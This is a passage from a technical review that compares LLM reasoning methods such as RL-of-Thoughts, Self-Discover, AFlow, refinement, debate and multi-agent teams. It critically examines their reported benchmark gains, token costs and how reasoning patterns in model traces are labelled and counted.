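| A language model chooses | 89.2 | 38.0 | 74.4 | 67.2 |
| Controller trained by reinforcement learning | 92.9 | 44.6 | 79.0 | 72.2 |

On GSM8K, where there was little room for improvement, the trained controller scored higher than a direct answer and every alternative scored lower.

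However, the comparison may not be fair. The figures in the last row match the paper's main results, which used a vote over three runs. The direct answer is a single reply, and the paper doesn't state whether the other five methods had a vote. Voting alone improves accuracy. In the main results, a single chain of thought with worked examples averages 67.5% on these tests, while a vote over four such chains averages 69.8%, which beats every alternative in the table and comes within 2.4 points of the trained controller.

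So part of the controller's five-point lead over a language model that chooses the next step itself may come from the vote. The controller leads plain voting by less than a point on both GSM8K and StrategyQA. On GPQA it leads by 5.8 points, or 26 of the 448 questions, so most of the evidence for the controller on this model comes from one test. A cleaner experiment would give every method the same three runs and the same vote.

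The researchers also tried a fine-tuned language model as the controller and gave it the full text of the reasoning. It averaged only 64.2%. This doesn't prove that seven scores are a better basis for choosing the next step than the text, since a network that large probably needs much more training. The wording of the step prompts seems to matter little, as rephrasing them raised the average by 0.2 points.

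### What it costs

On the three tests, Qwen2.5-7B used an average of 415 tokens per question for a direct answer, 2,367 with RL-of-Thoughts and about 5,400 with the four-way vote. These figures include input tokens. The controller appears to use less than half as many tokens as the vote, but the paper doesn't make clear whether the 2,367 tokens cover one run or all three.

The token count seems more likely to cover one run than three. RL-of-Thoughts generated 476 tokens per question on GSM8K. If that covered three runs, each would average 159 tokens, fewer than the 182 in a direct answer, even though the model also has to write seven scores with reasons after each step. If the count covers one run, the full system uses about 7,100 tokens, roughly 30% more than the vote. Most of the vote's tokens are worked examples in the prompt, which take less compute than newly generated text.

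The paper also reports that its method uses 78% as many tokens as Tree-of-Thoughts, which explores several branching lines of reasoning, but the averages in its cost table give 87%.

Training took 3,000 attempts at about 6,450 tokens each, or 19 million tokens. The paper reports this as less than 5% extra tokens per question, but only by spreading the total over what must be about 42,500 answered questions. For someone with a few hundred questions, training a new controller would use more tokens than answering them, though they could reuse an existing one.

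### Choosing once for each task

A system can avoid repeated self-evaluation by choosing its steps once for a whole type of task. Liu and colleagues' selector, described earlier, chose once per question, but in *Self-Discover*, Zhou, Pujara and colleagues (2024) had a model write one plan and use it for every question of the same type.

The model starts with 39 "reasoning modules", short pieces of general advice such as simplifying the problem, breaking it into smaller parts, questioning its assumptions or devising an experiment. It also gets a few example questions without answers. In the first call, it selects the useful modules. In the second, it adapts them to the task, so that advice to break up a problem might become an instruction to calculate each arithmetic operation in order. In the third, it turns the adapted modules into a plan with labelled blanks. The model then answers each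 question in one call by filling in the blanks.

In one task, the model has to name a shape from the drawing commands for its outline. With both plain chain of thought and Plan-and-Solve, it concluded too early that the outline wasn't closed. Following the *Self-Discover* plan, it first listed the start and end of every line, then found that the last line returned to the starting point and correctly answered that the shape was a heptagon.

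The tests covered BIG-Bench Hard (23 varied reasoning tasks), Thinking for Doing (choosing an action by working out what people know and want) and 200 MATH problems.

| Model and method | BIG-Bench Hard (%) | Thinking for Doing (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-L, direct answer | 56 | 30 | 45 |
| PaLM 2-L, chain of thought | 60 | 40 | 42 |
| PaLM 2-L, Plan-and-Solve | 61 | 42 | 49 |
| PaLM 2-L, Self-Discover | 67 | 69 | 50.5 |
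| GPT-4, direct answer | 58 | 51 | 70.5 |
| GPT-4, chain of thought | 75 | 52 | 71 |
| GPT-4, Plan-and-Solve | 73 | 53 | 70 |
| GPT-4, Self-Discover | 81 | 85 | 73 |

The gains on Thinking for Doing are very large. On MATH, GPT-4 gained two points over chain of thought, which amounts to four questions. It wrote a separate plan for each MATH problem, so the result doesn't test a single plan for the whole task. The researchers judged 87.5% of PaLM 2-L's MATH plans correct and traced about three quarters of the failures to calculation errors, which a better plan can't do much to prevent.

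Within BIG-Bench Hard, the gains were largest on tasks that need world knowledge, such as judging statements about sports or recommending films, and smaller on algorithmic tasks. Zhou, Pujara and colleagues suggest that a single chain of thought may leave out relevant knowledge that several modules together bring in.

*Self-Discover* also beat a vote over ten chains of thought with about a tenth as many calls, though each call is longer and the comparison covered only two BIG-Bench Hard tasks. It is also hard to tell how much the choice of modules contributed. In a test on four tasks, adapting the modules and turning them into a plan each raised accuracy beyond selection alone. Some of the benefit may come simply from having a detailed plan, even one written by another model. Llama 2 70B scored 52% on questions about ambiguous wording with a plan from GPT-4, and 42% with chain of thought.

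### Searching for a workflow

*Self-Discover* never checks whether its plan works. *AFlow* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) searches for a good procedure by testing many candidates on questions with known answers. Each candidate is a workflow, a short program that calls a language model one or more times. It can use ready-made components for generating an answer, reviewing and revising it, voting over several answers, or writing and testing code.

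The search starts from an almost empty workflow. It uses 20% of the dataset for validation, keeping the problems whose scores varied most across repeated runs. In each round it picks an earlier workflow, usually favouring those with high scores but sometimes choosing at random. A language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reads the results of earlier changes to that workflow and makes one new change. The system runs the new workflow five times on the validation questions and records whether the change helped. After at most 20 rounds, it keeps the best workflow and uses it for every remaining question.

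On GSM8K, accuracy fell when one change added a review step that altered answers without further reasoning. In a separate search without the ready-made components, AFlow produced a procedure similar to voting and reached 93.1%. These results fit the earlier evidence on refinement and voting.

The table gives the results for GPT-4o-mini. DROP questions require calculations on facts from a passage, MBPP is a set of short programming problems, and the MATH problems are all from the hardest level.

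| Test | Direct answer | Vote over five | Self-Refine | AFlow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68.1 | 68.9 | 60.8 | 73.5 |
| DROP | 68.3 | 78.8 | 70.2 | 80.6 |
| HumanEval | 87.0 | 91.6 | 87.8 | 94.7 |
| MBPP | 71.8 | 73.6 | 69.8 | 83.4 |
| GSM8K | 92.7 | 92.7 | 89.6 | 93.5 |
| MATH, hardest level | 48.6 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 56.2 |

AFlow had the highest score on every benchmark, but the vote may have been unusually weak. The paper reports a temperature of zero for GPT-4o-mini. If the vote also used this setting, its five answers would have been nearly identical, so voting would have added little. AFlow's gain on code may also depend on running tests, which gave it outside feedback that the other methods lacked.

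The search changes prompts and structure together, so the gains can't be credited to the structure alone. *Bilevel Optimization of Agent Skills via Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) uses one search for the structure and a separate process to refine the content.

The best workflow may also depend on the model. On HumanEval, GPT-4o-mini scored 94.7% with the workflow AFlow found for it and 90.8% with one found for DeepSeek-V2.5. The test portion has only about 131 problems, so the difference is five.

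Each search takes up to 100 passes through the validation questions, plus the calls that propose changes. *AFlow* doesn't include the search in its comparison of running costs. *Designing Domain-Specific Agents via Hierarchical Task Abstraction Mechanism* (2025) reports spending about $44 on one 20-round search. That is little for a workflow that will answer thousands of questions, but a new type of task needs a new search and a new set of questions with answers.

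Hao and colleagues compared RL-of-Thoughts with AFlow using Qwen2.5-7B, averaging over five runs. RL-of-Thoughts scored higher by 1.2 points on a 500-question MATH subset, 2.0 on GSM8K, 2.5 on StrategyQA and 7.4 on GPQA. They don't report how long AFlow searched or whether its answers went through the same three-run vote. In this test, AFlow's search brought no improvement over direct answering on GSM8K, where both scored 90.95%.

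## Finding recurring sequences of steps

The controller in RL-of-Thoughts logs the steps it chooses, so researchers can find recurring sequences by counting them in the log. Most models write their reasoning as continuous text, which researchers have to divide into labeled steps before counting. In both cases, a common sequence may not improve the answers.

### Counting the steps in a log

Hao and colleagues list the typical sequences that their system produced with Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. "Reason" is short for Reason one step.

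| Test | Questions | Two-step sequences | Three-step sequences |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 5,000 | Reason-Refine, Reason-Decompose | Decompose-Refine-Reason, Reason-Refine-Debate |
| GPQA | 448 | Reason-Refine, Reason-Debate | Reason-Refine-Debate, Reason-Decompose-Refine |
| StrategyQA | 687 | Reason-Debate, Reason-Refine | Reason-Decompose-Debate, Reason-Refine-Debate |

Reason-Refine comes first in the lists for MATH and GPQA, and Reason-Debate comes first for StrategyQA. Hao and colleagues suggest that refining makes up for the model's weak arithmetic on MATH and GPQA, which involve a lot of calculation. This is plausible, but Reason-Refine is also on the list for StrategyQA, which involves little calculation.

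The list doesn't include frequencies, so Reason-Refine might appear in most solutions or in a tenth of them, and the first sequence in each cell might be only slightly more common than the second. On GPQA's 448 questions, sequences found in 30% and 26% of solutions would be too close to rank.

It also has no chance baseline. Suppose 40% of all steps are Reason and 25% are Refine. Even if the controller ignored the previous step when choosing the next, about 10% of adjacent pairs would be Reason-Refine. If Reason-Refine made up 12% of pairs, it would hardly be a pattern, while a rarer pair at 6% would be a strong one if only 2% were expected by chance.

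The system's rules also affect the counts. All six two-step sequences start with Reason, partly because the code turns an opening Refine into Reason. A controller choosing at random among the four steps other than Terminate would therefore start with Reason half the time, and with Decompose and Debate a quarter of the time each. If it picked Refine for the first two steps, the sequence would be Reason-Refine.

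The five-step limit also rules out longer cycles. A five-step run contains three sequences of three steps, while a two-step run contains none. If Hao and colleagues counted every occurrence, the three-step sequences come mostly from questions that took many steps.

### Frequency and contribution

How often a step appears doesn't show how much it contributes. An arithmetic check used on every question adds nothing if the arithmetic was already right, and a rarely used step can correct the answer to every question it is used on. To measure each step's contribution, Hao and colleagues removed one type of step at a time and trained a new controller on the rest. The table compares the resulting losses with how many of the four sequences listed for that test contain the step.

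| Test | Step removed | Listed sequences with this step | Points lost, Qwen2.5-7B | Points lost, GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | Decompose | 2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| MATH | Debate | 1 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| MATH | Refine | 3 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| GPQA | Decompose | 1 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| GPQA | Debate | 2 | 8.0 | 8.7 |
| GPQA | Refine | 3 | 3.4 | 2.5 |
| StrategyQA | Decompose | 1 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| StrategyQA | Debate | 3 | 1.5 | 3.9 |
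| StrategyQA | Refine | 2 | 6.1 | 8.3 |

For Qwen2.5-7B, the step whose removal lowered the score most was Debate on MATH (from 76.7% to 74.0%), Decompose on GPQA (from 44.6% to 31.9%), and Refine on StrategyQA (from 79.0% to 72.9%). The same steps mattered most for GPT-4o-mini, although the other two steps, Debate and Decompose, swapped places on StrategyQA. On MATH and GPQA, Refine appears in the most listed sequences, but removing it lowered scores the least. The step whose removal lowered scores the most appears in the fewest sequences. The sequences come from a third model, Qwen2.5-14B, so the mismatch might be smaller within a single model.

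The losses are also an imperfect measure of each step's contribution. Without Decompose, Qwen2.5-7B scored 31.9% on GPQA, barely above a direct answer (31.3%) and well below a plain four-way vote (38.8%). The new controller may have used the remaining steps badly, or the reduced systems may have lacked the full system's three-run vote. The three losses on GPQA also add up to 24 points, although the full system gained only 13 over a direct answer.

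Small losses may come from retraining alone. Hao and colleagues also tested giving the controller an extra step that condenses the reasoning so far, and the average score fell by one point. A perfectly trained controller would ignore a step that doesn't help, so differences of about a point, such as the loss from removing Refine on MATH, could be training noise. Adding a step that rephrases the reasoning instead raised the average by 0.9 points.

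The two models had almost identical losses on the 5,000 MATH questions. Both answered 64 fewer questions correctly without Decompose and 134 fewer without Debate, and they answered 47 and 46 fewer without Refine. Random variation would normally produce larger differences between the models, so it is hard to know how much GPT-4o-mini's results add on this test.

Hao and colleagues also measured how much each step raised the score from the process reward model. Debate brought the largest gain in mathematics, Decompose in science and Refine on commonsense questions, which matches the removal test. But these scores have a correlation of about 0.2 with whether the final answer is correct, so they explain roughly 4% of the variation. The controller also selected when to use each step. If it used Refine mostly after poor steps, Refine would show large gains partly because those steps left more room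 for improvement.

A better experiment would pause many solutions partway, continue copies of each with randomly chosen next steps, and compare how many copies reach the right answer after each choice. Data like the random-step examples used to train Hao and colleagues' supervised controller could help answer the question.

### Labelling text that a model wrote freely

Without a log, researchers have to decide where one step ends and the next begins. Suppose a model working on the garden problem writes "10 × 1.8 = 18 purple flowers. Is that really 80% more than ten? Yes," and then moves on to the green flowers. One reader might mark a calculation, a check and a new subproblem, while another might mark the whole passage as a single calculation and so count no refinement.

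The sequences that can be found also depend on the available labels. In *A Comparative Study on Reasoning Patterns of OpenAI's o1 Model*, Wu, Peng and colleagues (2024) described six patterns in the output of o1, a model now mainly of historical interest. Two of the patterns are self-refinement and divide and conquer, which is another name for decomposition. They counted the patterns in 20 to 30 samples from each of four benchmarks.

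*Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs* (Li, Kargupta and colleagues, 2025) draws a list of 28 "cognitive elements" from research on human thinking, including decomposition, verification (checking a step) and backtracking (returning to an earlier step to correct it). GPT-4.1 searched about 192,000 traces (written-out solutions) for each element, marked where it started and ended, and scored it as absent, partly present or present.

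A fixed list can miss patterns that nobody thought to include. Neither of these two has a label for debate, although "strategy selection" in the longer list comes close. In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) instead derived their labels from the traces. GPT-4o generated 4,057 contrasts, such as top-down versus bottom-up analysis, from the responses of three reasoning models. A second model converted each contrast into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and a program used these to sort similar contrasts into six groups and keep the most central one from each. GPT-4o then assigned every response to one side of each of the six contrasts.

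This method can identify styles of reasoning but not sequences of steps, because it gives each response only one label per contrast. The six contrasts allow only $2^6 = 64$ profiles, and a solution that starts top-down and ends bottom-up has to be labeled as one or the other. Wu and colleagues' counts don't record order either.

Li and colleagues preserve the order of steps by linking each marked passage in a trace to the one that follows it. Their code uses separate kinds of link when one passage lies inside another or covers nearly the same text. To summarise a large set of traces, the code starts with the element that most often comes first, follows the most frequent link to a new element, and repeats this until it has seven elements. The summary may not match any real trace. If A usually leads to B in one group of traces and B usually leads to C in another, the summary can contain A-B-C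 even though no model wrote that sequence.

### Checking the labels

The usual check is to have two people label the same text independently. Raw agreement can look better than it is. If each person labels 90% of passages as calculation and the rest as checking, they will agree on 82% by chance, since $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. A measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e},$$

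where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the two people agree on 90% of passages, kappa is only about 0.44, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

Lee and colleagues asked four people whether their method's output was reasonable. The raters approved 92% to 97% of the output, depending on the stage, but only 51% of the labels from an older list of four behaviours. Each rater judged a different set of 25 responses, so agreement between them can't be measured. They also saw the finished analysis before judging it, and people may accept a plausible description that they would never have chosen themselves.

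Li and colleagues improved their labelling instructions using human feedback on a pilot set of traces. They also report an agreement score of 0.593, but for a separate task in which two people and GPT-4.1 labelled research papers. This score measures the reliability of the three raters' average, and the equivalent for a single rater is only about 0.33.

### What differs between tasks

All three studies found differences between tasks, though some of these differences come from the method. In Wu and colleagues' samples, o1 often restated the relevant context on HotpotQA and the requirements on Collie, a test of writing text under constraints. On mathematics and programming contests, it mainly used divide and conquer and reused known methods. But part of this difference comes from Wu and colleagues' definitions, which describe "context identification" as something o1 does on datasets that supply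 extra information and "emphasizing constraints" as something it does on datasets with constraints.

The samples are also very small. If a pattern appears in 10 of 25 solutions, its true rate could be from about 20% to 60%. Wu and colleagues list the most common patterns overall as "divide and conquer" and "self-refinement" in one place, but as "divide and conquer" and "systematic analysis" in another.

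In *The CoT Encyclopedia*, the categories changed with the task. They were fairly similar across the problem-solving benchmarks, but an instruction-following test added one about understanding the user, and safety tests added others, such as whether a response avoids risk or engages with it. Changing the categories helps describe a single benchmark but makes benchmarks harder to compare.

Across the three problem-solving benchmarks, the models tended to use similar styles on similar questions. Question similarity explained about 40% of the variation in style similarity. Part of this relationship may reflect differences between the benchmarks, since two used multiple-choice questions and the third, a set of MATH problems, did not.

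Lee and colleagues found that the format of training questions can affect a model's reasoning style more than their subject does. They trained 7-billion-parameter models by reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, either with answer options or without. This choice changed the models' style by up to 1.5 standard deviations, while changing the subject from mathematics to general knowledge changed it by less than 0.2. Models trained with options tended to consider several approaches early. Those trained without options followed one path and kept checking it, and they wrote "wait" 8.76 times per answer, compared with 1.89 for the models trained with options. The experiment varied the training questions, not the test questions, but it is still a reason for caution about attributing different patterns on a multiple-choice science test and a free-answer mathematics test to subject alone.

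Li and colleagues grouped problems by how clearly their goals and solution methods are defined. The problems ranged from well-defined calculations and word problems to open-ended design tasks, case analyses and dilemmas. On 30 problems that both people and models solved, the models checked their steps and progress much less on the open-ended problems, while people checked at about the same rate throughout. The researchers suggest that models learned to check from training on questions with verifiable answers.

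In the larger set, models most often began by reasoning forward from the given facts. They did so in 36% of traces on algorithmic problems and 45% on problems that require a diagnosis and a remedy. But the sequences most associated with success on these two types of problem began by picking out the relevant details.

### From correlation to intervention

Li and colleagues measure association with success by comparing how often an element and a correct answer occur together with how often they would do so by chance. For an element $x$ and success $s$, the measure is

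$$\frac{\log \dfrac{P(x,s)}{P(x)\,P(s)}}{-\log P(x,s)},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. If an element appears in 60% of traces, half of all traces are correct, and 36% have both, the value is about 0.18. In that case, 60% of the traces with the element are correct.

An element can be associated with success or failure without affecting either. On algorithmic problems, backtracking was associated with failure (a value of −0.173), probably because models backtrack when a problem is hard and something has already gone wrong. On the 30 shared problems, which were of other types, the models backtracked more in correct traces than in incorrect ones. The gap was much larger for verification, which had an average score of 0.79 in correct traces and 0.21 in incorrect ones.

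In this study, GPT-4.1 both labelled the elements and judged whether the answers were correct. For problems without a fixed answer, it might have scored a trace higher on both if the trace looked clear and well organised. This would create a correlation even if the element had no effect on the quality of the answer.

Settling such questions requires changing the pattern and checking whether the answers improve, which Wu and colleagues didn't do. They suggest that divide and conquer and self-refinement may be key to o1's success, but their evidence is how often the patterns appear. When they ran Self-Refine with GPT-4o, the model's average score across the four benchmarks fell from 18.4% to 5.6%, including a drop from 43.4% to zero on Collie. They attribute the Collie drop to formatting errors, so the result is weak evidence about whether o1 benefits from refining, but it does show that copying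 a pattern from a strong model can make another model worse.

Lee and colleagues did intervene, by working out which side of each contrast went with correct answers and then telling the models to reason that way. Accuracy on GPQA Diamond rose from 72.7% to 79.1%, and to 81.0% when a trained classifier chose the style for each question. But the models retried only the questions they had gotten wrong, so the test has the same flaw as refinement guided by an answer key.

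The first of these gains means that the models corrected about 23% of their wrong answers, while guessing at random among the four options would have corrected 25%. Random guessing isn't quite the right baseline, though, because a model that reasons again may repeat its mistake. Lee and colleagues also had models retry with randomly chosen styles, and the gain over that control is the fairest measure of how much choosing the right style helps.

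Li and colleagues converted the sequence of steps most associated with success on each type of problem into written instructions and placed these before the question, much like a *Self-Discover* plan. They tested 15 models on 50 problems of each type. The model had originally answered half of these correctly, so the test could show whether the instructions made answers worse as well as better.

The five strongest models gained 9.7 points on open-ended problems and 5.9 on well-defined ones. The five weakest lost an average of 3.6 points over all problem types, perhaps because following a plan while solving the problem was too difficult for them. Across all 15 models, the gains were 4.4 points on open-ended problems and 2.6 on well-defined ones, with standard errors of just over one point each, so the difference between the two gains could be due to chance.

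The strongest models gained the most, 18.8 points, on dilemmas, which have no answer key. GPT-4.1 graded those answers by comparing them with a response from Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had also written the instructions. The instructions may therefore have led models to write answers that resembled Claude's, whether or not they reasoned better. Li and colleagues compared the instructions with no instructions. Also testing the same elements in a shuffled order would help separate the effect of the sequence from that of having a detailed plan.

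## Comparing the patterns across types of task

A reasoning pattern can help much more on one task than on another and still be the best choice for both. So evidence that a pattern's effect varies by task doesn't show that people should switch patterns between tasks. Testing either claim requires running several patterns on the same model and the same questions.

### Four workflows on three tests

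Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of LLM Reasoning*, tested four workflows on Pangu-7B, an open-weight model that can answer directly or write out its reasoning first. They switched that reasoning off for the main comparison. In Plan-and-Execute, one copy of the model writes a plan and another carries it out. Reflection is one round of refinement. Interactive Debate resembles Du and colleagues' protocol, with a final model call that picks the most common answer. Adversarial Debate is the version with two opposed sides and a judge.

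The table shows accuracy in percent, with the change from a direct answer in brackets.

| Workflow | GSM-Hard (1,319 questions) | ARC-Challenge (1,172) | HumanEval (164) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 61.7 | 86.9 | 84.1 |
| Plan-and-Execute | 63.4 (+1.7) | 79.4 (−7.5) | 92.7 (+8.5) |
| Reflection | 67.8 (+6.1) | 91.8 (+4.9) | 89.0 (+4.9) |
| Interactive Debate | 62.1 (+0.4) | 90.3 (+3.4) | 85.4 (+1.2) |
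| Adversarial Debate | 48.4 (−13.3) | 82.5 (−4.4) | 78.7 (−5.5) |

Sampling error gives a sense of which differences to take seriously. If a model answers a share $p$ of $n$ questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The standard error is roughly how far a score would move with a different sample of similar questions. For direct answers, it is about 1 point on ARC-Challenge and 3 points on HumanEval. Plan-and-Execute gained 8.5 points on the code problems in HumanEval and lost 7.5 on the science questions in ARC-Challenge. That is a difference of 16 points, with a standard error of about 4, so the effect of planning does seem to differ between the two tests.

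The evidence that the best workflow differs between tasks is much weaker. Reflection came first on GSM-Hard and ARC-Challenge. On HumanEval, Plan-and-Execute solved 152 problems and Reflection solved 146, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Someone who used Reflection for every task would have solved at most six fewer problems than someone who used the best workflow for each.

Adversarial Debate lost on all three tests, probably because the negative side must disagree even with correct answers and the judge is another copy of the same small model. On GSM-Hard, it got 176 fewer questions right than answering directly did.

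The study doesn't compare the workflows with a plain vote that uses the same amount of compute. The workflow prompts told the model to think step by step, while the single-model runs used no extra prompting, so part of each gain may come from that instruction.

More accurate workflows didn't consistently use more tokens. On ARC-Challenge, Reflection was the most accurate workflow and Plan-and-Execute the least, yet they used about the same number of tokens, fewer than any other workflow. Interactive Debate was nearly as accurate as Reflection but used far more tokens, and Adversarial Debate used the most, around 70,000 on some questions. Wrong answers tended to use more tokens than right ones, probably because hard questions led to longer exchanges that didn't resolve them.

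Li, Yu and colleagues caution that they mainly tested one 7-billion-parameter model, Pangu-7B. Another of their experiments suggests that the choice of model matters a great deal for Reflection. They gave three models the same draft programs from HumanEval and asked each to revise them. Pangu-7B ended with 92.1% correct, a DeepSeek model with 86.6% and Qwen2.5-7B with 79.3%. When the models wrote plans for GSM-Hard or picked the most common answer on ARC-Challenge, their scores differed by little more than a point. Reflection may have ranked so high because Pangu-7B is unusually good at revising.

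The researchers also reran only one workflow per test with the model's own reasoning switched on. Plan-and-Execute scored 1.4 points lower on GSM-Hard, Interactive Debate scored 1.5 higher on ARC-Challenge, and Reflection scored 4.3 lower on HumanEval. Each change is less than two standard errors, and without reruns of the other workflows, we can't tell whether the ranking changed on any test.

### Refinement and decomposition rise and fall together

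Qwen2.5-7B was the weakest reviser in that experiment. Hao and colleagues used the same model to compare RL-of-Thoughts with fixed patterns, including Self-Refine, Least-to-Most and DeAR. DeAR repeatedly breaks the problem down, analyses the parts and revises earlier steps. The scores below are averages over five runs. MATH-500 is a 500-question subset of MATH.

| Method | MATH-500 | GSM8K | GPQA | StrategyQA |
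|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 74.96 | 90.95 | 31.16 | 68.53 |
| Self-Refine | 72.32 | 88.39 | 32.23 | 74.06 |
| Least-to-Most | 73.28 | 89.10 | 31.79 | 73.60 |
| DeAR | 69.92 | 87.84 | 35.71 | 71.03 |

Self-Refine and Least-to-Most both lost about two points on the mathematics tests, gained about one or less on GPQA and gained five or more on StrategyQA. The two patterns differed from each other by less than one point on every test. The task strongly affected whether the extra steps helped, but had almost no effect on whether splitting the problem or reviewing a draft worked better. DeAR, which combines the two, did better on GPQA and worse on the other three tests.

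The StrategyQA gain may have little to do with either pattern. In the main results for the same model, a single chain of thought with worked examples scored 74.4%, as high as Self-Refine, and a vote over four chains scored 78.5%. On GSM8K, Self-Refine used almost three times as many tokens as a direct answer and was less accurate.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (Mirzaei, 2026) compared several patterns on mathematics with a plain vote among sampled solutions. Mirzaei counted every token each method generated and gave the vote the same number. The tests used Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters and 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500. To find the vote's score at any token budget, Mirzaei sampled 16 solutions per question and repeatedly drew smaller groups from them.

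In 36 comparisons, no method reliably beat the vote. Ten results were reliably worse, all from methods in which the model inspects its own output, but only two remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. At 7 billion parameters, Self-Refine and a version of Reflexion that always retries scored 3.6 to 10.1 points below the vote. With the two smaller models, planning and debate performed about as well as the vote. The measure of computation leaves out input tokens, which favours debate.

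The choice of pattern matters in mathematics, at least for small models. Mirzaei tested only mathematics, so we can't tell from the study whether the patterns would rank differently in other subjects.

A pattern's effect can depend on the model as well as the task. In ordinary Reflexion, the model retries only if it judges its answer to be wrong. The smallest model judged every answer to be right, so it never retried, and Reflexion amounted to a single chain of thought.

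### Controllers trained on different tasks

If the best steps depend strongly on the subject, a controller trained on mathematics should do badly on commonsense questions. Hao and colleagues trained a separate controller on each of MATH, GPQA and StrategyQA, then tested all three on every benchmark with Qwen2.5-14B.

| | MATH (5,000 questions) | GPQA (448) | StrategyQA (687) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller trained on MATH | 80.38 | 51.34 | 81.22 |
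| Controller trained on GPQA | 80.76 | 53.57 | 80.64 |
| Controller trained on StrategyQA | 79.94 | 50.22 | 81.37 |
| Four-way vote, no controller | 80.04 | 45.54 | 80.06 |
| Gap between best and worst controller | 0.82 | 3.35 | 0.73 |
| Standard error of one score | 0.6 | 2.4 | 1.5 |

The gaps between controllers are about the size of the sampling errors. On MATH, the controller trained on GPQA answered 19 more questions correctly than the one trained on MATH. On StrategyQA, the controller trained for StrategyQA beat the one trained on MATH by one question. All three controllers were tested on the same questions, so the estimates of the differences between them are more precise than the standard errors imply. Matching the training to the task could still help slightly.

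Only on GPQA does the controller trained on the benchmark do much better than those trained on others, getting 10 and 15 more questions right. But some of its test questions seem to have been used in its training. GPQA has 448 questions, and Hao and colleagues list 448 for testing and 448 in the training pool, from which they selected the 255 that the model had got wrong. The controller sees only seven scores, so it can't memorise answers, but training could still fit its choices to those particular questions.

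Controllers trained on the same task can differ as much as controllers trained on different tasks. In another test, the researchers trained three controllers on MATH, each with a different language model doing the reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B scored 53.6% on MATH with the controller trained on its own attempts and 56.9% with the one trained on GPT-4o-mini's. This 3.3-point gap equals the largest gap between controllers trained on different tasks.

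A rule for responding to the state of a solution, such as whether the last step looks wrong or hard reasoning remains, seems to carry over between subjects. These results don't mean that one sequence of steps suits every subject, because the controller responds to the model's scores and a single rule can therefore produce different sequences on different tests. This would fit the removal experiments, in which a different step mattered most on each test.

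### How picking winners creates differences

Comparing many patterns on small samples can make their value appear to depend on the task even when it doesn't. *Strategist* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 methods, including Least-to-Most, Self-Refine and debate, on 40 benchmarks. Each method ran on three small Qwen3 models, with the models' own reasoning on or off, which gave 108 combinations per benchmark. The researchers chose the most accurate combination on up to 100 training questions, then measured its accuracy on 200 new ones.

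Suppose all 108 combinations had a true accuracy of 75%. On 100 questions, each score would have a standard error of 4.3 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 108 scores would typically be about 86%, and a different combination would win on almost every benchmark. The real distortion is smaller because all combinations answer the same questions, so their errors aren't fully independent. Even so, noise could largely explain why a different combination wins on each task. Testing the winners again on new questions would help rule this out.

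The study also tested whether strategies carry over to new tasks. In its main system, a language model writes reasoning strategies as programs and stores them in a library. For each of 10 new benchmarks, the system retrieved five strategies developed for other tasks and picked one using up to 300 practice questions. The chosen strategies averaged 81.4%, compared with 77.8% for the best of the 108 combinations, although that combination was chosen using fewer questions.

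The borrowed strategy scored 85.5% on BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, compared with 73.5% for the selected baseline, but it cost about 32 times as much. The library results suggest that good procedures often work on tasks other than the one they were written for. They don't show that one procedure works everywhere, because the system chose a procedure for each benchmark.

### Divisible and sequential tasks

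The largest differences between tasks appear with agents, which are models that act in steps using tools such as a search engine. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared a single agent with four types of team, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In a centralised team, a coordinator divides the work and combines the results, which is a form of decomposition. In a decentralised team, the agents debate. A hybrid team has a coordinator and some direct discussion between agents. Independent agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without a vote.

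The table lists the six tasks by how often a single agent succeeded. The changes are relative, so a rise from 40% to 50% would count as +25%.

| Task | One agent | Best team | Change, best team | Change, worst team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web research | 31.8% | 34.7% (decentralised) | +9% | −35% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | 35.0% (independent) | +2% | −19% |
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% (centralised) | +81% | +57% |
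| Repairing software | 52.2% | 51.1% (hybrid) | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | 34.6% (hybrid) | −39% | −70% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | 66.4% (decentralised) | +6% | −11% |

Kim and colleagues explain the contrast between finance and planning by how well each task can be divided. To assess a merger, one agent can study news and regulation, another the company's filings and a third the effect on operations, and a coordinator then combines their findings. In Minecraft, a single agent looks up the recipe for a wall, moves six blocks into place and crafts the wall. A centralised team assigned the recipe, the inventory check and the crafting to separate agents, although only the crafting agent was needed, and used much of its budget on messages.

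As in the comparison of Self-Refine and Least-to-Most, different kinds of structure tended to all help or all hurt on a given task. In finance, centralised teams scored 63.1% and decentralised teams 60.9%. In planning, every kind of team did much worse than a single agent. The choice between a team and a single agent mattered far more than whether the team's members divided the work or debated.

Division of labour may not account for the whole gain in finance. Independent agents, which had no coordinator and didn't communicate, still outperformed a single agent by 57%. Extra computation could also have contributed. The paper states that all systems had the same budget of about 4,800 tokens per attempt. But a single agent achieved three times as much success per 1,000 tokens as a centralised team, and their overall success rates were almost equal, which implies that the teams used about three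 times as many tokens.

The smaller differences in the table are unreliable. The command-line and software tests used only 20 tasks, so the result for any one model and type of team could be off by about 20 points. Averaging over eight models reduces this error only partly, because all eight attempted the same 20 tasks.

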